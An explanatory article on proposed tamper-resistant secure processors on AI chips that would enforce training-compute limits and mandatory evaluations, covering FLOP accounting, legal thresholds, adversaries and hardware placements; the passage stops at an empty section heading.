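# Secure processors on AI chips that block disallowed training runs

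## Background: training runs, AI chips and the proposal to put a guard on them

A secure processor on an AI chip is a proposed safeguard to stop developers from training AI models in ways that break a rule. Developers train large models on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Under the proposal, each accelerator would have a much smaller processor, sealed against tampering, built into it or mounted beside it. This processor would monitor the instructions and data going to the accelerator and block work that breaks a rule. One relevant rule is a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other requires the developer to evaluate the model at a set point partway through training, and the accelerators would not train it further until the developer had done so. No one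 has publicly shown a complete system of this kind.

Chips are an attractive place to enforce a rule because nobody can copy them for free. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with data and algorithms, which spread easily, and notes that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Existing laws with compute thresholds depend on figures that developers report about themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no jurisdiction with an independent technical check on those figures.

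### How developers train a large model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The weights start out random, and training improves them by repeating the same cycle of steps a huge number of times.

In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each next token. A formula measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then works back from that error through the model's layers to compute a gradient for every weight, which is how much, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would change the error. Finally, the weight update moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the steps repeat with the next batch.

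The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. One reason is hardware failure. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), citing Meta's own paper, reports that the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed hardware problems. Without checkpoints, the engineers would have had to restart from random weights each time. Checkpoints also complicate any rule about "one training run", because a developer can stop, keep the file for a month and resume on different chips in a different building.

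A model of this size does not fit on one chip. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. So developers cut the weights into shards and spread them over a group of many chips, and they usually run several groups in parallel on different batches. The chips in a group have to pass intermediate results to one another during each pass, and the groups have to combine their gradients before each update. This goes on for weeks. A slow network leaves expensive chips idle, so engineers give the links between chips nearly as much attention as the chips themselves.

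### How much computation a run takes

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. A short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula comes from work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and is still in everyday use; *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it for its compute figures. An appendix to *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, explains the factor of six for a single layer. The layer has n weights in a matrix W, input x and output y = xWᵀ. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the layer requires 2n FLOP. The backward pass involves two products of the same size. One carries the error back to the layer's input (the gradient with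 respect to x), and the other gives the gradient for the weights (with respect to W). Each takes another 2n, for 6n in all. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gets the same factor by counting two operations per weight and multiplying by three to cover the backward pass.

The estimate is slightly low because it leaves out some of the computation, notably part of the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another. A component-by-component count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12% higher than the formula's estimate for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 20% higher for the 70-billion-parameter one. The difference hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters more for a device that has to enforce an exact limit, because a training run near the limit could be over it by one method and under it by the other.

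Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters should be counted in the formula. Petrie and Aarne give the example of DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Using the total would overstate the compute by a factor of about eighteen.

Now a worked case. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters, all of them in use, on 33 trillion tokens:

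6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25, or about 10^26 FLOP

This run is large but no longer extreme. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses 10^15 FLOP per second as the peak rate of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs fall well short of this peak because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other, so 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and the example run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

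A cluster of that size is ordinary at the frontier, where O'Gara and colleagues already described more than 100,000 H100s as typical. The H100 is ageing and is now used largely as a unit for comparing computing power. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the worldwide stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The cluster in the example is under 1% of that stock.

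Dividing the total by the number of chips, though, gives only about 10^21 FLOP per chip. A single H100 would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The table applies the same arithmetic to some real models, using Shavit's totals for the two older ones and Epoch AI's for Grok 4. It assumes that each developer used H100s at the same rate and finished in 29 days, though none of them trained this way.

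| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 29 days | FLOP per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 310 | 10^21 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | about 2,600 | 10^21 |
| Worked example | 10^26 | 100,000 | 10^21 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500,000 | 10^21 |

The last column shows the difficulty. Even a perfectly accurate, perfectly protected counter on one chip would show the same reading after a month on a GPT-3-sized model as after a month on a model three hundred times larger. Knowing which data center the chip is in does not help much. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates how much training the largest site at the time could do in a month, but the same chips could have spent that month on one much larger model. To enforce a ceiling, the secure processors would have to combine their counts and reliably establish which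 counts belong to the same model.

### The parts around the accelerator

A developer describes the model in a software framework such as PyTorch or Google's JAX. The framework turns the description into a compute graph, a record of the required operations and their order, and divides the work among the chips. In each server an ordinary processor, the host CPU, sends the accelerator a stream of kernels, small programs that each carry out one step, such as multiplying two matrices. On Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's proprietary drivers translate the kernels into machine instructions. The accelerator reads weights and inputs from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory mounted beside it, runs the kernel and writes the results back.

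A chip sends results to other chips by one of two routes. Over short distances, Nvidia's chips use a direct link called NVLink, which joins 72 accelerators in the NVL72, a rack design that Petrie and Aarne describe. Over longer distances, data goes through a network interface controller (NIC) onto the data centre's internal network. Each NVL72 board carries two accelerators, one host CPU and two NICs. A separate network connects the servers to the internet and to the storage that holds checkpoints. Operators use a third network, for maintenance, to monitor the machines' physical state through the baseboard management controller, a small module on the board.

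Most of these components run firmware, low-level code on the device's own controllers. An owner can replace ordinary software at will, but firmware is harder to replace on a device with secure boot, which checks a cryptographic signature at start-up and runs only code the manufacturer has signed. Many devices add rollback protection, which rejects firmware with a version number lower than the one held in secure memory, so that nobody can reinstall an old release with a known vulnerability. Manufacturers have already used firmware to restrict what customers do with chips they own. Shavit cites Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining as an example.

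Secure boot controls what a device runs, and attestation lets someone elsewhere check the result. The device holds a secret key in its hardware and uses it to sign a statement about itself, typically including a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the firmware it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from a genuine device and hasn't been altered. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change. It can also attest to the program running inside it. Intel, AMD and Arm offer TEEs for CPUs. Nvidia has brought the same idea to its accelerators under the name confidential computing, at first only for jobs that fit on a single GPU.

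Much of the underlying technology is already on the market. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists some familiar uses: iPhones that block unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks on the chips in its own data centres, and video games that rely on a security chip to keep out cheats.

Commercial security features mostly protect an owner against somebody else, but here the party with a reason to cheat is the operator, who has the chip on the premises and can take it to a workbench. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these features typically do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and Shavit takes it as common knowledge in hardware security that unlimited access defeats both attestation and signed firmware. Published standards are also not always demonstrated on real chips. Pogorelec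 (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, covered a scheme from the company OPAQUE that ties a model's weights to approved machines, but the scheme's public demo used synthetic evidence and no real chips.

### From logging to blocking

The earliest design leading up to the proposal was meant to detect disallowed training runs, not block them. In 2023 Shavit, then at Harvard, suggested firmware that would briefly freeze an accelerator at random moments, copy the shard of weights in its memory and store a hash of the copy. The operator would have to keep a transcript of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, collect the hashes and check that training as the transcript describes would have produced those weights. For an operator with 100,000 chips and a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, Shavit calculated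 that some 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. A run the size of GPT-3 would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

Those figures are encouraging for large runs, and the chip has to do little under the scheme. But the inspectors would generally arrive after the model exists, and as Shavit acknowledged, its owner could by then have copied the weights without leaving a trace. Inspectors could lower their threshold to catch a run earlier, but they still could not halt it from the chip.

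Two American reports introduced halting in January 2024. CNAS outlined a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence, meaning a signed, expiring permission from the manufacturer or a regulator. On its own, such a licence turns the whole chip on or off, whatever the chip is doing. A RAND Corporation working paper came closer to a compute ceiling. According to Ansari's summary, it noted that the H100 already has internal counters for FLOP, memory accesses and traffic over its links, and that extra logic could hold those counts to a maximum set by a licence. Making permission depend on a test was also under discussion. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, told Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at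 Bay*, that a protocol could allow a model to be deployed only after it had scored well enough on a particular evaluation. The rule about continued training came later.

Both rules appear together in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024. Its list of possible uses includes limits on the total FLOP of a training run and a requirement to build standard evaluations into the training of sufficiently large models. The memo also changed the position of the guard. Instructions would have to pass through a "compliance processor" before they could load into the accelerator, an arrangement the memo called an interlock. The processor was meant to be programmable, so that rules could change without new hardware, and any successful bypass was meant to leave the chip permanently disabled. The same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set out the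 idea at greater length in an interim report, also titled *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

Three full reports followed in April 2025, commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The reports call the secure processor a "guarantee processor". The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes chips that limit training compute, and chips that require regular capability tests during training and stop training if the model exceeds a set score. The second report, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering. The third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers agreements between states.

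The overview openly scales back the original idea. David Dalrymple, who came up with flexHEG and co-wrote the overview, had first imagined a bug-free, tamper-proof device that would enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by itself, with no need to report to any authority. Petrie and colleagues concluded that key parts of this were probably not feasible for early versions, politically as well as technically. Many safety properties are hard to define precisely enough for a chip to check. Nobody could justify that much trust in a device before it had been widely used, so early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns the chips and where they are. The 2025 reports keep on-chip enforcement as one possible configuration. In another, the chip can run anything, and the guarantee processor only produces evidence that others can verify.

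These mechanisms are still designs. The 2024 memo rated their components between levels 2 and 6 on the nine-level scale that engineers use for technological readiness, and said that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still placed on-chip compute metering at level 2 or 3, technically plausible but without a working prototype. That rating rests on published work and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree, so it could miss something a chipmaker has built in private. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a chip-design paper from July 2026, draws on recent feasibility reviews to conclude that most enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals that an engineer could not yet build from.

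## Deciding what the rule says and whom it must hold against

A sentence such as "no training run may use more than 10^26 FLOP" might be enough for a treaty, but a chip could not apply it. Someone would first have to decide which operations count, what to do about failed experiments and when to treat two runs as one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer many of these questions for companies that estimate their own training compute under the EU's AI Act, but several of the answers would be hard to apply on a chip.

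### Which operations count

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in particular anything that directly updates its weights. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) therefore counts along with pre-training, the main run. So does the compute for generating synthetic data (training text written by a model), unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to favour those that score well. The general rule seems to cover both the attempts and the weight updates.

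The exclusions are harder to apply on a chip. Providers may leave out evaluations, the training of reward models (which score attempts in reinforcement learning), and experiments that researchers learned from but that fed nothing into the model. This work uses the same kinds of kernel as work that counts. A forward pass is the same arithmetic whether its output goes into a training set or an evaluation report, and nobody knows in advance which experiments will fail. A hardware rule would have to either require operators to declare the purpose of each job, with some way to check the declarations, or count more than the Commission does.

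A chip's count of training operations can be much higher than the legal total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. The Commission lets them leave this repeated work out of the total, but a counter on the chip would include it. If a developer recomputes everything, the work rises from six operations per weight per token to eight, so the chips would count about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP for a run with a legal total of 10^26.

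Numerical precision complicates estimates of FLOP from hours of chip use, even though the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. Chips do low-precision arithmetic faster. An H100's peak rate is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so an estimate made without knowing the precision could be wrong by a factor of two. An exact limit leaves no room for error, whereas the Commission asks only that an estimate be within 30% in the provider's best judgement.

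The law also depends on what a model is for. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, or only to predict the weather, falls outside the rules for general-purpose models. A limit based only on FLOP would treat it the same as a language model trained with that much compute.

The Commission treats training runs as one when they contribute to the same model, which includes the large pre-training run and all later development by the same provider or on its behalf. Pausing for a month or fine-tuning after release doesn't reset the compute total, and if a developer merges the weights of two models, the compute used for both counts. Other considerations apply when a different company modifies the model. A secure processor can't directly determine which company is in charge, so a hardware rule would more naturally add up compute according to the weights being trained, provided the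 processors keep a trustworthy record of where each run's starting weights came from.

Even careful definitions will become outdated. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that continuous training and frequent updates are making it harder to identify a discrete "training run". They add that each definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply with the rule but defeat its purpose.

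### The thresholds now in law

Under the AI Act's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as posing systemic risk. The 100,000-H100 cluster in the earlier example would pass that threshold in just under three days.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. According to Ansari, it also covered well-networked clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak rate of the example cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law later that year, uses the same 10^26 threshold and explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

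Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU rules by demanding documents, running its own evaluations, requiring corrective steps and imposing fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

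None of these thresholds prohibits training above it. In the EU, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but can go on training. The provider can also argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. A legislature that wanted chips to stop training at a set amount of compute would have to write a new rule and decide whether anyone could grant exceptions.

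### Whether compute still tracks capability

Regulators use training compute because it has predicted fairly well what a model can do, and because developers know it, at least roughly, before the model exists. Erben and colleagues still consider it the best proxy available before deployment, but find that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

One reason is that algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months (uncertainty range 5 to 14 months). If that continued, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in a little over two years, or in about one and a half to four years across the uncertainty range.

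Developers can also build on earlier training. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, although it can add a lot of capability. In distillation, a developer uses the outputs of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller one with far less compute, and the EU guidelines leave the teacher's own training out of the smaller model's total. Under a reporting law, a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the smaller model. This route would be less useful against a ceiling enforced on every chip, because the teacher would have to stay under the ceiling too. Developers could still distill from a teacher that already existed or that someone had trained on uncontrolled chips.

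A more basic difficulty is that a limit on training doesn't restrict compute spent after training. Models that reason at length before answering can do more than their training compute would suggest.

The usual reply is that regulators can change the threshold. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when technology makes this necessary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof FLOP caps that would halt training, with broad capability tests used to adjust the caps. Regulators could lower the cap whenever a model matched an earlier level of performance with less compute. The paper would keep the cap alongside the tests, because a test can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of.

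Erben and colleagues would instead raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly, and 10^25 already catches too many older ones. They also suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would now be 5 × 10^25, based on Grok 4. The Commission hasn't taken this up. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

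The two recommendations conflict because the thresholds serve different purposes. A threshold for identifying the frontier should rise as the frontier advances, while a ceiling meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve, which brings more developers under the rule. Ansari cites Puri's warning that thresholds low enough to catch dangerous small models would disrupt much ordinary academic and business work.

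A compute ceiling is therefore easier to justify as a limit on the very largest runs than as a guarantee that every smaller run is safe. This weakness matters less for the evaluation rule, because there the FLOP count only determines when a test is due, and the test itself measures capability. Under either rule, the threshold stored in the chip has to be changeable.

### Proving compliance or preventing violations

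Verification means checking that everyone follows the agreed rules, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use the term. Enforcement here means preventing the violation. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the two to taxation, where employers withhold tax from wages before workers receive them and auditors examine the accounts afterwards. (They also count later fines and seizures as enforcement.)

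A secure processor could either stop a disallowed training run or keep evidence of it, but stopping a run places much heavier demands on the hardware. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. For enforcement, the enclosure must also permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the secure processor or extract its keys.

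Enforcement is also riskier for the chip's owner, since whoever controls the guard could misuse it. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification systems that also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also note that proving a model used fewer than a given number of operations doesn't show whether the limit was right.

### Who might try to cheat

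How strong the guard has to be depends on who wants to defeat it and whether they mind getting caught. Petrie and Aarne describe three cases relevant to disallowed training.

| Use of the processor | Likely cheat | People involved | What the design must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company acting in secret | A small number of trusted employees | Resist software attacks, and make physical tampering likely to show up in random inspections |
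| Treaty verification | A state acting in secret | Possibly hundreds of specialists | Leave evidence that the state cannot hide, in a design that its rivals can audit |
| Treaty enforcement | A state that may break the treaty openly | Possibly thousands of specialists | Disable the chips before the state can free enough of them to train on |

The number in the first row is small because companies have trouble keeping large conspiracies quiet. It isn't a hard limit, since dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. States have more practice at secrecy. A state might also help design or manufacture the guard for a treaty, which would give it a chance to build in a subtle weakness.

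Ansari instead sorts adversaries by their means. Commercial actors would mostly look for flaws in firmware or disguise their workloads, and Ansari thinks signed firmware and secure boot could in principle deal with much of this. Well-resourced non-state groups could also physically attack selected chips, so the guard's circuits would need physical protection, which would take up some chip area and power. States have specialised laboratories that can alter individual chips, but Ansari thinks altering thousands would be economically implausible even for them. The greater danger from a state is a backdoor added during design or manufacture, which would be in every chip of a production run.

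Ansari concludes from this that the guard doesn't have to be perfect. It should make cheating cost companies and non-state groups more than complying would, and it should ensure that a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence, much as nuclear inspections aim to detect diverted material. This standard seems right for the first two rows of the table. It doesn't help much in the third, because a state that has openly left a treaty has no reason to worry about evidence of tampering.

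The defender still has some advantage there, because an attacker would have to compromise many chips. Stealing a model's weights might take only one compromised device, while the example run of 10^26 FLOP would need 100,000 compromised H100s for a month, or 10,000 for most of a year. Petrie and Aarne are less confident than Ansari that physical attacks would stay small in scale, since a determined state could turn a successful method into a routine process. A flaw in the guard's software would be worse, because the state could exploit it across its whole fleet.

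Petrie and Aarne argue that cheating should not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect verification that still deters cheating. The example is awkward because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention.

### How much burden is tolerable

Stronger protection costs more, and operators will accept only a limited increase. In what they call a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the acceptable cost increase at 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political backing. For a $10 billion data centre, those increases would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. The 20% increase would probably be acceptable only for something like a treaty, which would also need the strongest guard.

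Beyond the purchase price, Petrie and Aarne want the guard to add little power consumption or network delay, leave the accelerators about as reliable as before, and raise few false alarms. In the 29-day example run, seven hours of mistaken stoppages would waste about 1% of the machine time, which is the lower end of the everyday allowance.

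## Where the secure processor sits and what passes through it

A secure processor cheap enough for everyday use and one strong enough to resist attacks by a state would probably be different pieces of hardware, and much of the difference would come from where they sit. A processor on the accelerator die could read almost everything on the chip, but only the chip's designer could put it there. A third party could plug a card into a spare slot, but the operator could more easily feed that card false readings. Wherever it sits, the secure processor needs data that shows what the accelerator is doing and some way to interrupt the work. Both must remain reliable when the operator is trying to defeat them.

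The table compares seven placements, mostly using assessments by Petrie and Aarne. Most of these guards have not been built, so the entries on blocking and faking are judgements rather than test results.

| Placement | What it can read | Can it block work? | How easily could someone fake its readings? | Whose help it needs | Fits existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | Potentially everything on the chip | Yes | Hardest, because the signals stay inside the chip | Chip designer | No |
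| Separate chiplet | Whatever the designer routes through it | Yes, if it is on the data path | Hard inside a sealed enclosure | Chip designer | No |
| Logic in HBM | Weights, gradients and intermediate results | Yes, if it controls access to the memory | Hard | Memory maker and chip designer | No |
| New firmware on existing on-chip processors | Most of the chip's state | Yes | Hard, if the start-up checks hold | Chip designer, who must sign the firmware | Yes |
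| NIC | Traffic between servers, perhaps HBM | Only traffic that passes through it | Hard for that traffic, easier for HBM | NIC maker and data centre operator | Yes |
| Plug-in card or management module | Power use, perhaps HBM | Only indirectly, such as by limiting power | Easiest of the hardware options | Server maker, perhaps the chip designer | Yes |
| Software in a TEE on the host | The code and data it loads | No, because the operator can run other software | Hard remotely, easier with physical access | Software developer | Yes |

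### Inside the accelerator package

An attacker who wanted to change the signals between an on-die guard and the rest of the accelerator would have to alter the silicon itself. The factory would also make the two together, so nobody could divert accelerators before the guard was added. The main drawback is auditing, because outsiders would have to trust a small part of a large, secret design. Petrie and Aarne suggest addressing this by putting the guard in a self-contained block and publishing only that block's plans.

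A chiplet is a separate piece of silicon in the same package. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip, partly because outsiders could examine it more easily and partly because it could work with several kinds of accelerator. Somebody could intercept the accelerators before the secure processors are attached, so the report proposes pairing the two cryptographically so that an accelerator can't run without its own secure processor. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more general method, in which components compare identifiers and stop working if someone recombines them. Pairing requires some logic on the accelerator, so even a separate chip requires help from the accelerator's designer.

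A secure processor in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be next to the weights and gradients. It could take snapshots of them and recalculate a random sample of the accelerator's results to check that the chip had done the reported work. HBM is hard to manufacture and every leading accelerator uses it, so one design might cover several brands. But current HBM can do little or no programmable computing. Petrie and Aarne base this option on efforts by Samsung and SK Hynix to put processors in or near the memory to improve efficiency.

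Accelerators already contain small processors that could serve as the secure processor. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 cores based on RISC-V, an open-source processor architecture. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor (GSP), which communicates with the driver on the host CPU and can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. On recent chips, a different on-chip processor checks the GSP's firmware at start-up, and a dedicated security engine handles attestation and encrypted commands.

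New firmware could turn some of these cores into a guard without new hardware. Petrie and Aarne give a licence check as a simple example. Auditors could make each licence renewal depend on evidence, collected by software on the host, that recent work had followed the rules. This is probably the quickest way to build a guard with any ability to block work. However, Nvidia would have to sign the firmware, and outsiders would find it hard to confirm what the firmware does on a proprietary chip. The guard would also be no more secure than the chip's existing start-up checks.

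Existing cores may be too slow for the more demanding checks. Petrie and Aarne would like a guard that can repeat the work of one of the 192 arithmetic units on a Blackwell GPU, the generation after the H100. That is about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, probably far more than small management cores can supply.

### Elsewhere in the server

The NIC is the most promising part to replace, because data already has to pass through it to reach other servers. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 has programmable processors and encryption hardware, and handles up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. Amazon uses its own NICs as a security boundary between customers in its Nitro system. It also fits its own NICs to NVL72 racks, so a third party's part can go into an Nvidia system. But the large cloud companies have built their own network hardware and protocols, and replacing these with a guard's version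 would be expensive.

Network processors also enforce some rules already. On the newer Vera Rubin racks, Nvidia's DOCA software enforces access policies and encrypts traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *Nvidia Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. StorageReview describes a related feature of the BlueField-4 network processor that gives data centres a single control point for setting up and isolating AI systems. These products isolate customers from one another and block intruders. The operator sets the policies, so the same hardware could hold the operator to a training rule only if someone else set them.

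A guard in the NIC would miss any data that stays inside a rack. The 72 accelerators in an NVL72 exchange data over NVLink, so a job that fits on them needn't send its gradients through a NIC. This matters little for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, because 72 chips running at the useful rate assumed earlier for an H100 would need about 110 years to reach it, and chips five times as fast would still need 22. It matters more for fine-tuning, which takes far less compute. A developer could do a useful amount of further training inside one rack while an evaluation was overdue.

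NICs and switches have information only about the devices directly connected to them, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, and a host CPU may have information only about its own server's connections. None of them has information about the whole cluster. The NIC also doesn't carry the kernels that the host CPU sends to accelerators in the same server. The NIC could instead try to read the accelerators' HBM through direct memory access, which lets one device read another's memory without going through the CPU.

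A plug-in card might be able to do the same thing over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a server's processors and its cards. Each NVL72 tray has eight slots for PCIe drives, and some may be free. Another candidate is the replaceable module that handles server management. It already has access to power readings, and an operator could swap it without replacing the whole board. But neither device is on the main data path, so their memory readings would pass through other components, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify them on the way.

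Reading the HBM from outside also conflicts with Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which customers use to keep their models secret. Petrie and Aarne noted that this mode blocks direct memory access by third-party devices. Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) still lists GPUDirect RDMA, which gives NICs and other devices this access, as unsupported. Nvidia would therefore have to make an exception for a guard in a NIC or a spare slot.

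Power measurements avoid this conflict and are hard to falsify without physically modifying the machine, but they reveal much less than instructions or memory contents. They would therefore support only simpler rules. An existing flexHEG prototype relies on power measurements. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues also reported work on a proof of concept for their fuller design, using off-the-shelf parts that cost under $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend this proof of concept to meet their full security requirements.

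Software on the host is the easiest option to deploy. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, have been developing software that produces a credible record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys held in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary session key signs the code and data loaded afterwards. An auditor with the complete logs can check the signatures. However, the operator can run different software without the checks, so this method can show that a particular run followed the rules but can't stop another run that breaks them. Petrie and Aarne consider host software a good place to develop automatic checks that could later move to dedicated hardware.

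### How an interlock works

A device that only takes measurements can receive false data while the real work goes on elsewhere. An interlock avoids this because the data it checks is the same data that the accelerator then uses. In the flexHEG design it works roughly as follows:

1. A secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory, the interlock and the secure processor. The interlock is the only route in or out for data and instructions.
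2. A kernel arrives from the host CPU, or intermediate results arrive from another accelerator. The interlock decrypts them, confirms that they came from an approved source and places them in a buffer, a small temporary store.
3. The secure processor reads the buffer and applies the rule, using its own record of the accelerator's earlier work.
4. If the rule allows the work, the interlock passes the contents on. If not, it holds them back, and the accelerator has nothing new to run.
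5. Results leave by the same route. The interlock encrypts them so that only approved devices can read them, and the secure processor can attach a signed record of the computation behind them.

The secure processors hand out the encryption keys when a cluster starts up, which also gives them a reliable list of the cluster's chips.

Checking all traffic before releasing it might be too slow on a busy link. A practical interlock could instead let the traffic through, check a copy, and stop the traffic when it finds a violation. The delay would hardly matter for a compute ceiling. If the guards in the example cluster of 100,000 H100s reacted a minute late, the cluster would perform another 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.0024% of the permitted run.

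The main advantage of this design is that the secure processor can treat the accelerator as a black box. An accelerator can work only on what it receives, and it can contribute to a larger run only by sending its results out. If the secure processor controls both channels, it doesn't need details of the accelerator's internal circuits or reliable reports from the accelerator about itself. This makes the secure processor easier to adapt to new chips, and chip designers have to share fewer secrets.

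Petrie and colleagues suggest a minimum design for cases where nobody outside the manufacturer can vouch for the accelerator. The secure processor would handle all information entering and leaving the accelerator, and it would rely on its own clock. Even this would give an upper bound on the computation, since a chip can't perform more FLOP than its peak rate multiplied by its running time. The actual number could be much lower, and the traffic alone doesn't show exactly what the accelerator did between input and output. To learn more, the secure processor would need memory snapshots, or would have to repeat a random sample of the calculations itself.

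The interlock could be a block on the die, a chiplet, part of the HBM, or a separate component that works as a network relay or switch. If it's in the NIC, the enclosure would have to be larger and also contain the host CPU, because the kernels come from there. The server's separate connection to storage and the internet would need its own interlock, because traffic on that connection doesn't pass through the NIC.

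### Keeping up with the data

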